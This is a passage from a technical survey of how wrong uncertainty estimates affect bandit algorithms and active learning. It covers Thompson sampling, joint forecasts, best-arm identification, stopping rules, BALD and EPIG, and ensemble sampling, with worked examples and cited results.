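The two coins differ in the forecast of two tosses. The fair coin gives each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4. The second coin gives two heads a probability of 1/2 and two tails the other 1/2. A forecast of several outcomes together is a joint forecast, and a forecast of one outcome is a marginal forecast. For an arm that pays 1 or 0 with unknown success rate $\theta$,

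$$P(\text{two successes}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

so the joint forecast of two pulls reveals the posterior variance exactly. It also separates the two versions of the untried arm B from the first example. The correct version gives two successes a probability of 1/3, and the faulty version, which has no spread, gives 1/4.

The joint forecast also determines how the player should learn. After one head, the forecast for another is the probability of two heads divided by the probability of one, which is 0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the other. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) prove a general version for a learner who updates a summary of the data instead of storing all of it. For the total error of the learner's future marginal forecasts to be at most $\epsilon$ nats, the summary must retain all but $\epsilon$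 nats of the information that the data carry about future outcomes jointly.

### What marginal forecasts miss

The loss from using only marginal forecasts grows with the number of arms. Suppose there are $A$ arms, and the player knows that $A-1$ of them give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The last arm either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the player considers these equally likely. In this example, from *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), exact Thompson sampling has constant regret as $A$ grows, while a player with only marginal forecasts has regret of order $A$.

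Under exact Thompson sampling, the draw for the last arm equals 1 with probability 1/2, so the player tries the arm with that probability in each round until the first try. If the arm is good, the player waits one round and loses 0.5 on average. If it is bad, the player loses 0.5 on the single try. The expected regret is therefore 0.5 for any number of arms.

All $A$ arms look the same to a player with only marginal forecasts. If this player picks at random until something changes, it makes $A-1$ other pulls on average before trying the last arm, and its expected regret is $A/4$, or 250 with 1,000 arms. Skipping arms already tried would roughly halve the regret, while always breaking ties in favour of the first arm would make it linear. A joint forecast of two pulls would be enough to identify the last arm.

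Joint forecasts also matter across options. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two of four films to a viewer, who is equally likely to be either of two types. Each type is almost certain to like a different one of the first two films and dislike the other. A random viewer has a 50% chance of liking each of these films and a 62% chance of liking each of the other two, so marginal forecasts favour the third and fourth. But about 13% of viewers would like neither of those, while almost every viewer would like one of the first two.

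Wen and colleagues also prove a regret bound for a player who has good joint forecasts. In each round, a forecasting model generates $\tau$ imagined payouts for every arm. The player computes the posterior that these payouts would give, draws the arms' means from it and pulls the best arm. If the KL divergence between the exact joint forecast and the model's is at most $\epsilon$ on average in every round, then

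$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\ln K} + \left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\right)T.$$

The first term is Russo and Van Roy's bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second comes from the limited number of imagined payouts, and the third from forecasting error. The guarantee is near-optimal only when forecasts are very long and very accurate. With ten arms, the second term makes the bound useless unless $\tau$ is above 50. Over 10,000 rounds, making the second and third terms each as small as the first would take about 43,000 imagined payouts per arm and a forecasting error of about 0.0006 nats.

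In the proof, forecasting error adds to the bound only to the extent that it changes the player's probability of pulling each arm from what it would be with exact forecasts.

### Errors that do not change the choice

Adding the same amount to every arm's draw does not change which draw is highest, even if the amount is random. Suppose two shop displays have estimated effects of 0.6 and 0.5, each with its own uncertainty of standard deviation 0.1. The season also adds the same unknown amount to both, with standard deviation 1. The player should pick the second display 24% of the time. A player who ignores the season also picks it 24% of the time, although the intervals for each display are then about a tenth as wide as they should be.

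A player whose intervals are right for each display separately, but who treats the two displays as independent, picks the second display 47% of the time. This player's posterior passes every test that checks one display at a time.

The player who forgot the season will make a mistake at the next update. If the first display brings in 1.5, the likely reason is a good season, which would have helped both displays, but this player will credit the first display. Forgetting the season is harmless only if the player does so when drawing samples and still updates with the right model.

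Upper-confidence-bound methods are also unaffected by a constant added to every arm's bound. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) point out in *CLEAR*, a paper on prediction intervals, that adding the same constant to every option's estimate is no better than greedy play. Such intervals can still have perfect average coverage if they are too wide for familiar arms and too narrow for new ones. Thompson sampling instead explores forever if every arm's posterior has the same fixed width. With a gap of 0.1 between two arms and a fixed standard deviation of 0.1 for each, the player would pull the worse arm 24% of the time, however much data came in.

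### Ranking and scale

Azizi and colleagues argue that many rules for choosing the next observation depend more on the ranking of the uncertainties than on their scale. This is exactly true for a rule that always measures the most uncertain option, because multiplying every uncertainty by ten doesn't change which option is most uncertain. They also apply the argument to upper confidence bounds, but it holds only in part there, and it fails for Thompson sampling.

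Suppose arm A has an estimate of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and arm B has an estimate of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The table shows the effect of multiplying both standard deviations by the same factor, which always leaves B more uncertain than A. The upper bound is the estimate plus two standard deviations.

| Factor | Arm with the higher upper bound | Chance that Thompson sampling pulls B |
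|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 1.7% |
| 1 | A | 14.5% |
| 2 | B | 29.8% |

Halving the posterior standard deviation cuts exploration to less than an eighth of its original level. The effect also builds up over time, since by Fan and Glynn's result regret then grows at least about as fast as $T^{3/4}$.

Researchers who use upper bounds also have to deal with the scale of the uncertainty. *NOMU* (2021) describes a neural-network method meant to capture relative uncertainty, but its optimisation experiments still set a constant that multiplies the width of the bounds. For functions with values between about −1 and 1, the constant starts at a value that makes the average width after eight observations between 0.05 and 0.5, and it increases if the optimiser proposes a point almost identical to an earlier one. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) finds that replacing the standard bounds with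 calibrated ones makes the search more exhaustive.

The scale is irrelevant in some problems where the data have no units. In *DT-PBO* (2025), a person compares two options at a time, and the rule that selects the next pair depends only on the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. Scale matters for numerical payouts, which do have units. In the earlier Gaussian example, four pulls averaging 0.5 gave a posterior mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Multiplying both the prior variance and the noise variance by 100 keeps the mean at 0.4 but raises the standard deviation to 4.5. Thompson sampling would then explore much more.

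### When the player needs no uncertainty at all

In some problems, a player can ignore uncertainty and still do well. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a player who sees a feature vector $X$ for each new customer before choosing an arm. Each arm $i$ has its own unknown weights $\beta_i$ and gives an average reward of $X\cdot\beta_i$. The greedy player estimates the weights by least squares and always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward.

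Suppose there is one feature, equal to $+1$ for half of the customers and $-1$ for the rest. Unless the two estimates are exactly equal, the greedy player sends one kind of customer to the first arm and the other kind to the second, so both arms keep getting customers. Payouts from both kinds are equally informative about an arm's weight. The player therefore corrects wrong estimates without deliberately exploring.

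The general condition, which Bastani and colleagues call covariate diversity, is that for some $\lambda_0>0$ and every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X\cdot u\ge0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. With two arms, the greedy player divides the customers by the sign of $X\cdot u$, where $u$ is the difference between the two estimated weight vectors. The condition ensures that the customers on either side vary in every direction, whatever the estimates are. Uniform features on a region around zero satisfy it, and so do independent features that take the values $\pm1$ with equal probability.

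The errors in the weights then shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, so the player picks the wrong arm only for customers for whom the two arms' expected rewards differ by at most order $1/\sqrt t$. If such customers are not unusually common, they make up a fraction of order $1/\sqrt t$, and each mistake adds regret of at most the same order. The regret in round $t$ is therefore of order $1/t$, which adds up to order $\ln T$, the best possible rate.

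Covariate diversity fails easily. If one feature is a constant, so that one arm can be better for everyone, bad estimates can send every customer to the same arm. The ordinary bandit is the extreme case because a constant is its only feature. In the first section's example, the greedy player had about a 70% chance of never trying the better arm. With more than two arms, an arm may look best for no customer. Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy player can still succeed in such problems with some probability, but its average regret grows linearly if there is a fixed chance of getting stuck. Their alternative, Greedy-First, starts greedily and switches to a standard exploring method if a statistical test finds that some arm is not getting varied enough data.

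In their simulations, the greedy player beat Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound methods when the condition held, but could do poorly otherwise. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and co-authors on 524 public datasets, in which greedy play had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. The datasets cover subjects such as medicine, natural language and sensor readings, and their rows served as the contexts, so the player probably saw a lot of variety. The count does not show how much the greedy player lost on the other datasets, and the result would not help predict how greedy play does in a problem with a fixed set of arms.

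### Which measurements predict regret?

Interval coverage is a weak predictor of regret, the distance from the true minimum at the end of a search. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested this relationship in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* by searching for the minimum of an unknown function, with ten random evaluations followed by 90 chosen ones. They ran each of four kinds of model 1,000 times, with ten random starts on each of 100 problems. They chose points by expected improvement, which favours points likely to beat the best value so far by a lot, so their results may not carry over to Thompson sampling.

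Across all runs, calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies, had a correlation of 0.28 with regret, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in regret. Within a single kind of model, the correlation mostly disappeared. It was 0.02 for Gaussian processes, which had the lowest regret, and negative for the worst kind, a simple Bayesian neural network that did worse than random search.

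Foldager and colleagues also multiplied the models' standard deviations by factors from 0.01 to 100. Regret rose quickly only when the calibration error exceeded about 0.08, which is extreme. By a rough calculation, a correctly centred forecast has an error of about 1/12, or 0.083, when it is either almost infinitely narrow or almost infinitely wide. At the same calibration error, overconfident models did better than underconfident ones. This does not contradict the long-run results for Thompson sampling, in which narrow posteriors are the greater danger, because these searches were short and the goal was to find one good point.

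Recalibrating the models during the search did not generally lower regret, and one likely reason is the shortage of data. With 25 test points, the observed frequency for a perfectly calibrated model's 50% level has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the correction can easily make calibration worse. By contrast, *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reports that recalibrating after every step with a confidence-bound rule led to a lower minimum, or to the same one in fewer steps. The scale of the uncertainty affects such a rule directly, which may explain some of the difference.

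Joint log-loss predicts regret much better than marginal log-loss, at least in the tests so far. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. If a player wrongly treats the all-or-nothing coin as fair, the extra joint log-loss is zero for one toss, 0.69 nats for two and 6.2 for ten. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a model with a small marginal log-loss can lead to decisions no better than random guessing, while a small joint log-loss guarantees nearly optimal ones.

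*The Neural Testbed* measures both on classification problems generated by random neural networks. The table gives results for some of the methods Osband and colleagues trained on these problems. The last two columns are KL divergences from the true label probabilities, in nats, for one label and for ten labels together.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
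| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling of the weights | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Accuracy, calibration error and the one-label score hardly separate the methods. The two with the best joint forecasts even have slightly worse calibration.

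*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* then used six such methods, including a small add-on network called an epinet, as the sampler in a bandit with 1,000 arms and 50,000 rounds. Regret had a correlation of −0.01 with the marginal score (bootstrap interval −0.23 to 0.21) and 0.73 with the joint score (0.65 to 0.81), so the joint score accounts for about half of the variation in regret. The same pattern appeared in a set of reinforcement-learning tasks.

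Each method contributed several points, one for each random seed, so the correlation of 0.73 mostly reflects differences between the six methods. Foldager and colleagues' results show that a correlation across kinds of model can disappear within each kind. The 0.73 is therefore good evidence for using the joint score to choose between methods, but weaker evidence that improving one method's joint score will lower its regret.

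Wang, Sun and Grosse argued in 2021 that joint log-likelihood adds little to marginal scores in practice. Their disagreement with Osband and colleagues may come from the choice of test inputs. Random points in a high-dimensional space are mostly unrelated, so the joint forecast for them is close to the product of the marginal forecasts. Osband and colleagues therefore use a different test in high dimensions, one that repeats the same pair of inputs several times.

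## How do wrong uncertainty estimates mislead active learning?

In active learning, an error in the posterior does harm only if it makes the player take the wrong measurement or stop at the wrong time. Which errors do this depends on what the player is trying to learn.

### Estimating every arm equally well

Suppose a company wants an equally reliable estimate of how much customers like each of its products. Customers disagree widely about some products and hardly at all about others. After $T$ pulls of an arm whose payouts have variance $\sigma^2$, the sample average has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/T$. To make the largest of these errors as small as possible, the player should make them all equal, which means pulling each arm in proportion to its variance. With $n$ pulls in total, arm $k$ gets

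$$T_k = n\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

and every arm then has an expected squared error of $\sum_j\sigma_j^2/n$.

Take two arms with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and 100 pulls.

| Pulls of the quiet and the noisy arm | Error for the quiet arm | Error for the noisy arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 (ideal) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The player in the last row has the two variances swapped. Their worst error is five times that of a player who ignores the variances and splits the pulls evenly.

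The player usually has to estimate the variances from the same pulls, and an early underestimate can persist. Suppose the player pulls each arm twice and then always pulls the arm with the largest estimated error. If the noisy arm's first two payouts lie within 0.2 of each other, its estimated variance is at most 0.02, and the player spends the other 96 pulls on the quiet arm. With Gaussian payouts, this happens in about 4% of runs. The noisy arm's average, based on only two pulls, then has an expected squared error of 4.5. These runs add 0.17 to the arm's overall error, which is more than the ideal error of 0.1. An overestimate does much less damage because it leads to more pulls of that arm, which correct the estimate.

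Antos, Grover and Szepesvári, who introduced this problem, guard against underestimates by pulling every arm at least $\sqrt n$ times, or ten times here. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead replace each variance estimate with an upper confidence bound. For payouts between 0 and 1, their first rule pulls the arm with the largest value of

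$$B_k = \frac{1}{T_k}\left(\hat\sigma_k^2 + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T_k}}\right),$$

where $\hat\sigma_k^2$ is the estimated variance and $\delta = n^{-5/2}$. An arm with few pulls has a large second term, so the player returns to it even if its payouts have looked steady.

This protection keeps the split too close to even when the budget is small. Suppose the variances are 0.25 and 0.028, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Even with accurate variance estimates, the rule gives the noisy arm only 53 of 100 pulls, so the player loses nearly all the advantage over an even split. The noisy arm's share rises to 65% with 10,000 pulls and 82% with a million, short of the ideal 90%. A second rule uses a bound that is tighter for arms with small variance. In simulations with two Gaussian arms, the excess error over the ideal split shrank steadily as $n^{-3/2}$ for both this rule and the method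 with $\sqrt n$ forced pulls. The first rule took longer to reach that rate.

A variance estimate can also mislead when its errors are related to errors in the estimated mean. If an arm pays $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, its sample variance is largest when its sample average is close to the true mean of zero. The player therefore pulls the arm more when the estimate of its mean is already good than when it is bad. Carpentier and colleagues paired such an arm with a Gaussian one and found that the excess error grew with the difference in variance. The excess error did not grow with two Gaussian arms, for which the sample mean and variance are independent.

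### Finding the best arm

A player who only wants to know which arm is best can neglect the clearly poor arms but has to keep measuring the close rivals. Plain Thompson sampling measures those rivals too rarely. If a rival has posterior probability $p$ of being best, Thompson sampling pulls it about once every $1/p$ rounds, and each pull lowers $p$ only by a roughly constant factor.

If two arms' means differ by 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.2, splitting pulls evenly brings the posterior to 99% confidence in the better arm after about 87 pulls, and to 99.9% after about 153, if the payouts are typical. Thompson sampling needs about 630 rounds for 99% and 7,500 for 99.9%, according to a rough calculation that treats the better arm's mean as known. Each further tenfold cut in the posterior probability of error takes Thompson sampling more than ten times as many rounds, but adds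 only about 70 pulls under an even split.

Top-two Thompson sampling, one of the rules in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, changes the method slightly.

1. Draw one set of arm means from the posterior. The best arm in the draw is the leader.
2. With probability $\beta$, usually 1/2, pull the leader.
3. Otherwise, keep drawing until some other arm comes out best, and pull that one.

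In the paper's test on five arms with success rates from 0.1 to 0.5, plain Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%. The top-two rules also needed fewer than half as many measurements as an equal split among the arms, because they rarely pulled the worst ones. In the long run, their posterior probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially, and with $\beta=1/2$ the exponent is at least half the best any method can achieve.

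With two arms and $\beta = 1/2$, the player pulls each arm exactly half the time as long as the posterior gives both arms some chance of being best, so other errors in the posterior don't affect the sampling. With more arms, the posterior determines how the player divides the remaining pulls among the rivals.

Shang, de Heide and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification*, make this dependence explicit. Step 3 is slow once the player is nearly certain, since a posterior that is 99.9% sure of the leader produces a different arm only once in 1,000 draws. Their variant instead pulls the rival $j$ with the smallest value of

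$$W(i,j) = \frac{(\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma^2\,(1/T_i+1/T_j)},$$

where $i$ is the leader and $\hat\mu$ denotes the average payout so far. The posterior probability that $j$ is better than $i$ is roughly $e^{-W}$, so this is the rival that is hardest to rule out. The leader doesn't have to come from a random draw either. Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, prove guarantees for a version that uses the arm with the highest average.

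If the player assumes half the true noise variance for every arm, every $W$ doubles and the choice of rival stays the same. If the player makes this mistake for only one rival, and has already pulled the leader many times, that rival appears ruled out after about half the pulls needed to rule it out. The player then pulls it too rarely, even though it may be the best arm.

### Deciding when to stop

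Misestimating every arm's uncertainty by the same factor does not change which rival the player chooses, but it does change when the player stops. If the exact posterior probability that the leading arm is best is 95%, a player who assumes half the true noise variance will calculate 99%. If the player assumes a quarter of the true variance and calculates 99%, the exact probability is only 88%.

Even with the right noise level, stopping as soon as the posterior reaches a fixed level can cause many errors. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) simulates experiments that compare two versions of a product, with up to 5,000 observations of each. The player starts with a flat prior, checks the posterior after every observation and stops once the new version has a 95% probability of being better. When the versions did not differ, the player declared the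 new one better in 30.3% of experiments. A one-sided 5% significance test, checked after every observation, leads to exactly the same decisions.

The error comes from the prior. If the true differences were drawn from the player's prior, the new version would be better in at least 95% of the cases where the player stopped, because the posterior probability is at least 95% at every possible stopping point, so its average is too. But a flat prior puts almost all its probability on enormous differences, while the simulated difference was zero. When there is no difference, wrongly choosing the new version loses no reward, though switching to it may cost money.

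The usual protection is to stop on the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is an effect drawn from a stated prior, divided by their probability if there is no effect. When there is no effect, the average of this ratio stays at 1 however often the player checks, for the same reason that the average of $1/p_t$ stays constant in Liu and Li's argument. A nonnegative quantity with a constant average of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A player who stops at 20 therefore wrongly declares an effect at most 5% of the time, whatever proper prior they chose for the effect. In the simulations the rate was 1.6% to 1.9%. However, when there was a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the player needed about 500 observations of each version on average, compared with 185 for the player who stopped at 95%.

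A wrong prior can still make the estimate of the effect inaccurate. Schultzberg and Frånberg compared several priors in a second simulation, always stopping on the Bayes factor. The table shows the false positive rate and the mean squared error of the effect estimate, multiplied by 1,000.

| Prior | False positives | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian, no earlier experiments | 1.1% | 3.0 |
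| True distribution of effects | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| Learned from successful experiments only | 1.3% | 4.5 |
| Learned from two different programmes pooled together | 0.7% | 10.4 |

Both badly learned priors did worse than the simple Gaussian that used no history. More data of the same kind would not have fixed either one.

Best-arm identification needs similar protection. Shang and colleagues also use a flat prior, and they stop when the leader's posterior probability exceeds a threshold close to 1 that depends on the number of pulls. For Gaussian arms, they prove that this keeps the error rate below the chosen limit. A fixed threshold of 99% would not limit errors to 1% on every problem. With the gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.2, any method with that guarantee needs at least 112 pulls on average, by a lower bound they quote from Garivier and Kaufmann, but the posterior typically passes 99% by about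 the 87th pull when pulls are split evenly between the arms.

Unknown variances create another way to stop too soon. Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann (2022), in *Dealing with Unknown Variances in Best-Arm Identification*, compare two measures of the evidence. One puts the estimated variance into the formula for a known variance. The other allows for the possibility that the variance is larger than it looks. Suppose one arm is known to have a mean of 0.5 and the first two payouts of another are 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.8 and an estimated variance of 0.01. The two measures are

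$$\frac{2\times0.3^2}{2\times0.01} = 9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac22\ln\left(1+\frac{0.3^2}{0.01}\right) = 2.3.$$

In their experiments, the threshold for a 1% error rate is about 5.1 at this point. After two pulls, a player using the first measure would stop and a player using the second would continue.

Jourdan and colleagues prove that the first measure can break the error guarantee under some sampling rules, even if the player multiplies the threshold by a constant. But in their experiments with ordinary sampling rules and at least two initial pulls of each arm, the measured error rate stayed well below the limit. In hard problems, allowing for the unknown variance raises the minimum number of pulls only slightly, by a factor of at most $d/\ln(1+d)$, where $d$ is the largest squared gap divided by the smaller variance of the two arms. For the gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.2, this bound is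 1.12.

A player who can draw posterior samples but cannot calculate probabilities can stop once no draw in a batch contradicts the current answer. However, most batches of a few hundred draws would miss a rival with a 0.1% chance of being best. *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (2024), which deals with arms that have several qualities at once, draws the batch from a widened posterior. If the standard deviation is doubled, a Gaussian rival with a 0.1% chance of being best comes out best in about 6% of draws, so a batch of 50 would nearly always reveal it. A posterior that is deliberately too wide can therefore be safer for deciding when to stop, as it was for regret in linear bandits.

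### Choosing which labels to buy

Active learning often aims to train a model that predicts well by choosing which examples to have labelled. A natural rule is to request the label the model is least certain about. But this rule counts aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty, so the learner can end up using its whole labelling budget on examples whose outcomes are pure chance.

The remedy is to measure how much a label would reveal about the model's unknown parameters $\theta$. This is the mutual information between $\theta$ and the label $Y$,

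$$I(\theta;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(\theta,Y)}{p(\theta)\,p(Y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(Y\mid\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(Y)\big] = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y\mid\theta)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew $\theta$. In 2011, Neil Houlsby and co-authors proposed requesting the label with the highest score, a method they called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

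Suppose the posterior puts equal weight on two models, each of which states a probability that the label is 1.

| The two models' probabilities | Total entropy | Expected entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The combined forecast is 50% in every row. In the first row both models forecast 50%, so the label gives no evidence for one over the other. In the last row one label is enough to determine which model is right.

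For numerical outcomes with Gaussian noise, the score is $\frac12\ln(1+v/\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the epistemic variance and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. If two quantities both have $v=1$ but noise variances of 1 and 9, a reading of the first gives 0.35 nats and a reading of the second 0.05, so the less noisy reading is more informative. The noisy arm needed more pulls when the aim was to estimate every mean equally well. The starting point also differs here, because the noisy arm needs nine times as many readings to reach the same epistemic variance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this type to choose which stored experiences a game-playing program should study again. The standard method favours experiences that the program predicted badly, many of which are just noisy. The uncertainty-based score did better than the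 standard method on a set of Atari games.

BALD depends entirely on epistemic uncertainty, so an overconfident posterior can disable it. In the first section's example, one pull of the untried arm B scores 0.193 nats and one pull of arm A scores 0.040, so the player pulls B. If an overconfident posterior instead fixes B's success rate at exactly 0.5, B's score is zero and stays there. Thompson sampling would still pull B 27% of the time.

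A less extreme error can correct itself. If the player wrongly gives B the distribution Beta(10,10), as though B had already been pulled 18 times with nine successes and nine failures, B's score is 0.024. The player then starts with A, but each pull of A lowers A's score, and after about eight pulls B's score is higher.

### Information that the learner will use

Even with an exact posterior, a high BALD score does not guarantee a useful label. Suppose a drug either always works or never works in adults, and independently either always works or never works in children, with even odds for each. A result from an adult and a result from a child both score 0.693, but a doctor who will treat only adults has no use for the child's result. Large models have many parameters that affect only a few unusual examples, and BALD may select those examples first.

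In 2023 Freddie Bickford Smith and co-authors proposed a prediction-oriented score, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It measures how much the label at $x$ would reveal about the label at an input $x_*$ that the learner will have to predict, averaged over such inputs:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(Y_x;Y_{x_*})\big].$$

If the only inputs that matter are adults, an adult's result scores 0.693 and a child's scores zero.

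EPIG requires more of the posterior than BALD does because it depends on the joint forecast of two labels. Suppose one model predicts a 0 for both of two patients and the other predicts a 1 for both. One patient's result then reveals the other's, and EPIG is 0.693. If an approximation gives the right forecast and epistemic uncertainty for each patient but treats the patients as independent, BALD is unchanged but EPIG falls to zero. A learner using EPIG with this posterior would have no basis for choosing among labels.

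### Is epistemic uncertainty the kind that more data removes?

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove, and measure it by the mutual information above. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. In a medical version of Young's example, all the records come from adults, and the drug's effect in children is unknown and unrelated to its effect in adults. By the usual measure, the uncertainty about the next child is 0.693 nats, all of it epistemic. A million more adult records would not reduce it, but one child's result would remove it.

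Young concludes that some uncertainty is irreducible noise, some disappears with more data of the same kind, and some disappears only with data from a different source. Some cases fall in between. For example, if one record in 1,000 came from a child, the learner would need on the order of 1,000 records before the uncertainty fell much.

Young accepts that most practitioners would take "reducible" to mean reducible by some data, but points out that many systems respond to high uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. Young's objection has less force against active learning. A learner that can choose whom to test, and whose posterior is exact, gives the child a BALD score of 0.693 and tests the child. The problem arises when the pool of available examples contains no children. The same problem occurs in Phan and colleagues' example of the drug and its additive, where the player kept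 taking the one action that revealed nothing.

Young also proves that more data of the same kind can increase the epistemic uncertainty. In one simulation it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of observations grew from 2 to 32. This is less alarming than it sounds. Young's measure counts only the uncertainty due to one hidden feature of the problem, and in that simulation the labels are also related in other ways. The total uncertainty about a label cannot rise on average as data come in. If $\theta$ includes everything that connects the labels, Young's corrected score for choosing data is

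$$I(\theta;Y_x) - I(\theta;Y_x\mid Y_{x_*}) = I(Y_x;Y_{x_*}),$$

which is the quantity that EPIG averages, and it is never negative.

Young's results on ensembles matter more in practice, because many learners estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how much they disagree. If the training data determine a single best forecast, more training brings every network closer to it. In the example with two groups, the best forecast for the unseen group is the average over both possibilities, so well-trained networks all predict that average. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version in which the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. A learner using BALD with the fully trained ensemble would have assigned almost no value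 to the one label that could settle the question.

Ensembles can also overestimate uncertainty. In linear models with more parameters than data points, the disagreement between an ensemble's members depends on the spread of their random starting values. If the starting values have standard deviation $\alpha$ and the prior for the parameters has standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct value. Starting values three times as spread out as the prior make the variance nine times too large.

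### Does calibration help?

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, tested whether better-calibrated ensembles lead to better choices of data. They trained models to predict properties of materials, such as formation energy (the energy released when a compound forms). In one experiment they removed every compound containing fluorine from the training data, and in another every compound containing iron. The network's average error in formation energy was about 0.04 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds in both experiments. On compounds containing the removed element, it was 1.09 for fluorine and 0.06 for iron.

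Dale and colleagues set aside 20% of the unfamiliar compounds as a test set and let the learner add the rest to the training data in stages, taking the most uncertain compounds first. One uncertainty estimate was the disagreement among five networks, and another came from 500 variations of a single network. The learner used each estimate either uncorrected or with one of two corrections fitted to the errors on familiar compounds. One correction multiplied the uncertainties by a constant and the other used a small neural network. The researchers ran every version with five random seeds and compared it with picking compounds at random.

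For formation energy with fluorine removed, random picking matched or beat every version until the learner had added about 20% of the available compounds. The versions based on variations of one network overtook random picking only after adding about 50%. With iron removed, the ensemble of five networks did slightly better than random picking, but by less than the variation between seeds, and calibration made no noticeable difference. Random forests and boosted trees, which are not neural networks, gave similar results for formation energy. For band gap, a second property, no version beat random picking with fluorine removed.

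The paper's title suggests that poor calibration on unfamiliar compounds may have caused the failures, but the experiments support this only weakly. Fluorine was the harder case for calibration, but predictions there were also about 30 times worse than on familiar compounds, so the two problems are hard to separate. No version had well-calibrated uncertainties for the unfamiliar compounds, because both corrections came from familiar ones. The first correction only rescaled the uncertainties, so it could hardly have changed which compounds the learner picked.

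The way the learner used the uncertainties may also explain part of the result. The test set was a random sample of the same unfamiliar compounds, so random picking produced training data that resembled it. Picking the most uncertain compounds favours unusual ones, and a whole batch may consist of near-duplicates that give the model much the same information. EPIG would account for the first problem, and a joint forecast for the whole batch would address the second. Calibrating each compound's uncertainty separately addresses neither. The researchers could test the title's suggestion more directly by ranking the available compounds by the model's true errors, which they know because they have every label. If a learner with that ranking still did no better than random picking, calibration could not be the main problem.

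## How good are the samplers that approximate the posterior during the task?

Without a conjugate model, a player has to approximate the posterior again after each payout. Some methods keep several randomly perturbed copies of a model. Others run an optimiser with added noise, so that its outputs are spread roughly like the posterior. Neural networks usually require further shortcuts.

### Ensemble sampling

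In ensemble sampling the player keeps $m$ copies of the same model. Each copy starts from its own random draw from the prior and adds its own random noise to every payout. In each round the player picks one copy at random and pulls the arm that is best under that copy. For a linear bandit with features $x_s$ and payouts $r_s$, copy $j$ has the weights

$$\theta^j_t = V_t^{-1}\left(\sum_{s\le t} x_s\,(r_s+\xi^j_s) + \sqrt\lambda\,\zeta^j\right), \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s\le t}x_sx_s^\top,$$

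where $\xi^j_s$ and $\zeta^j$ are standard normal noise that never changes once the player has drawn it, and $\lambda$ is the prior precision.

If the arms had been fixed in advance, the noise inside the brackets would have covariance $V_t$, so the weights would vary around the usual estimate with covariance $V_t^{-1}V_tV_t^{-1} = V_t^{-1}$. This is the exact posterior covariance for payouts with noise of variance 1. In the first section's Gaussian example, with four pulls that average 0.5, a copy's estimate is 0.4 plus a fifth of the sum of five standard normal draws, so its variance is 0.2, as in the exact posterior.

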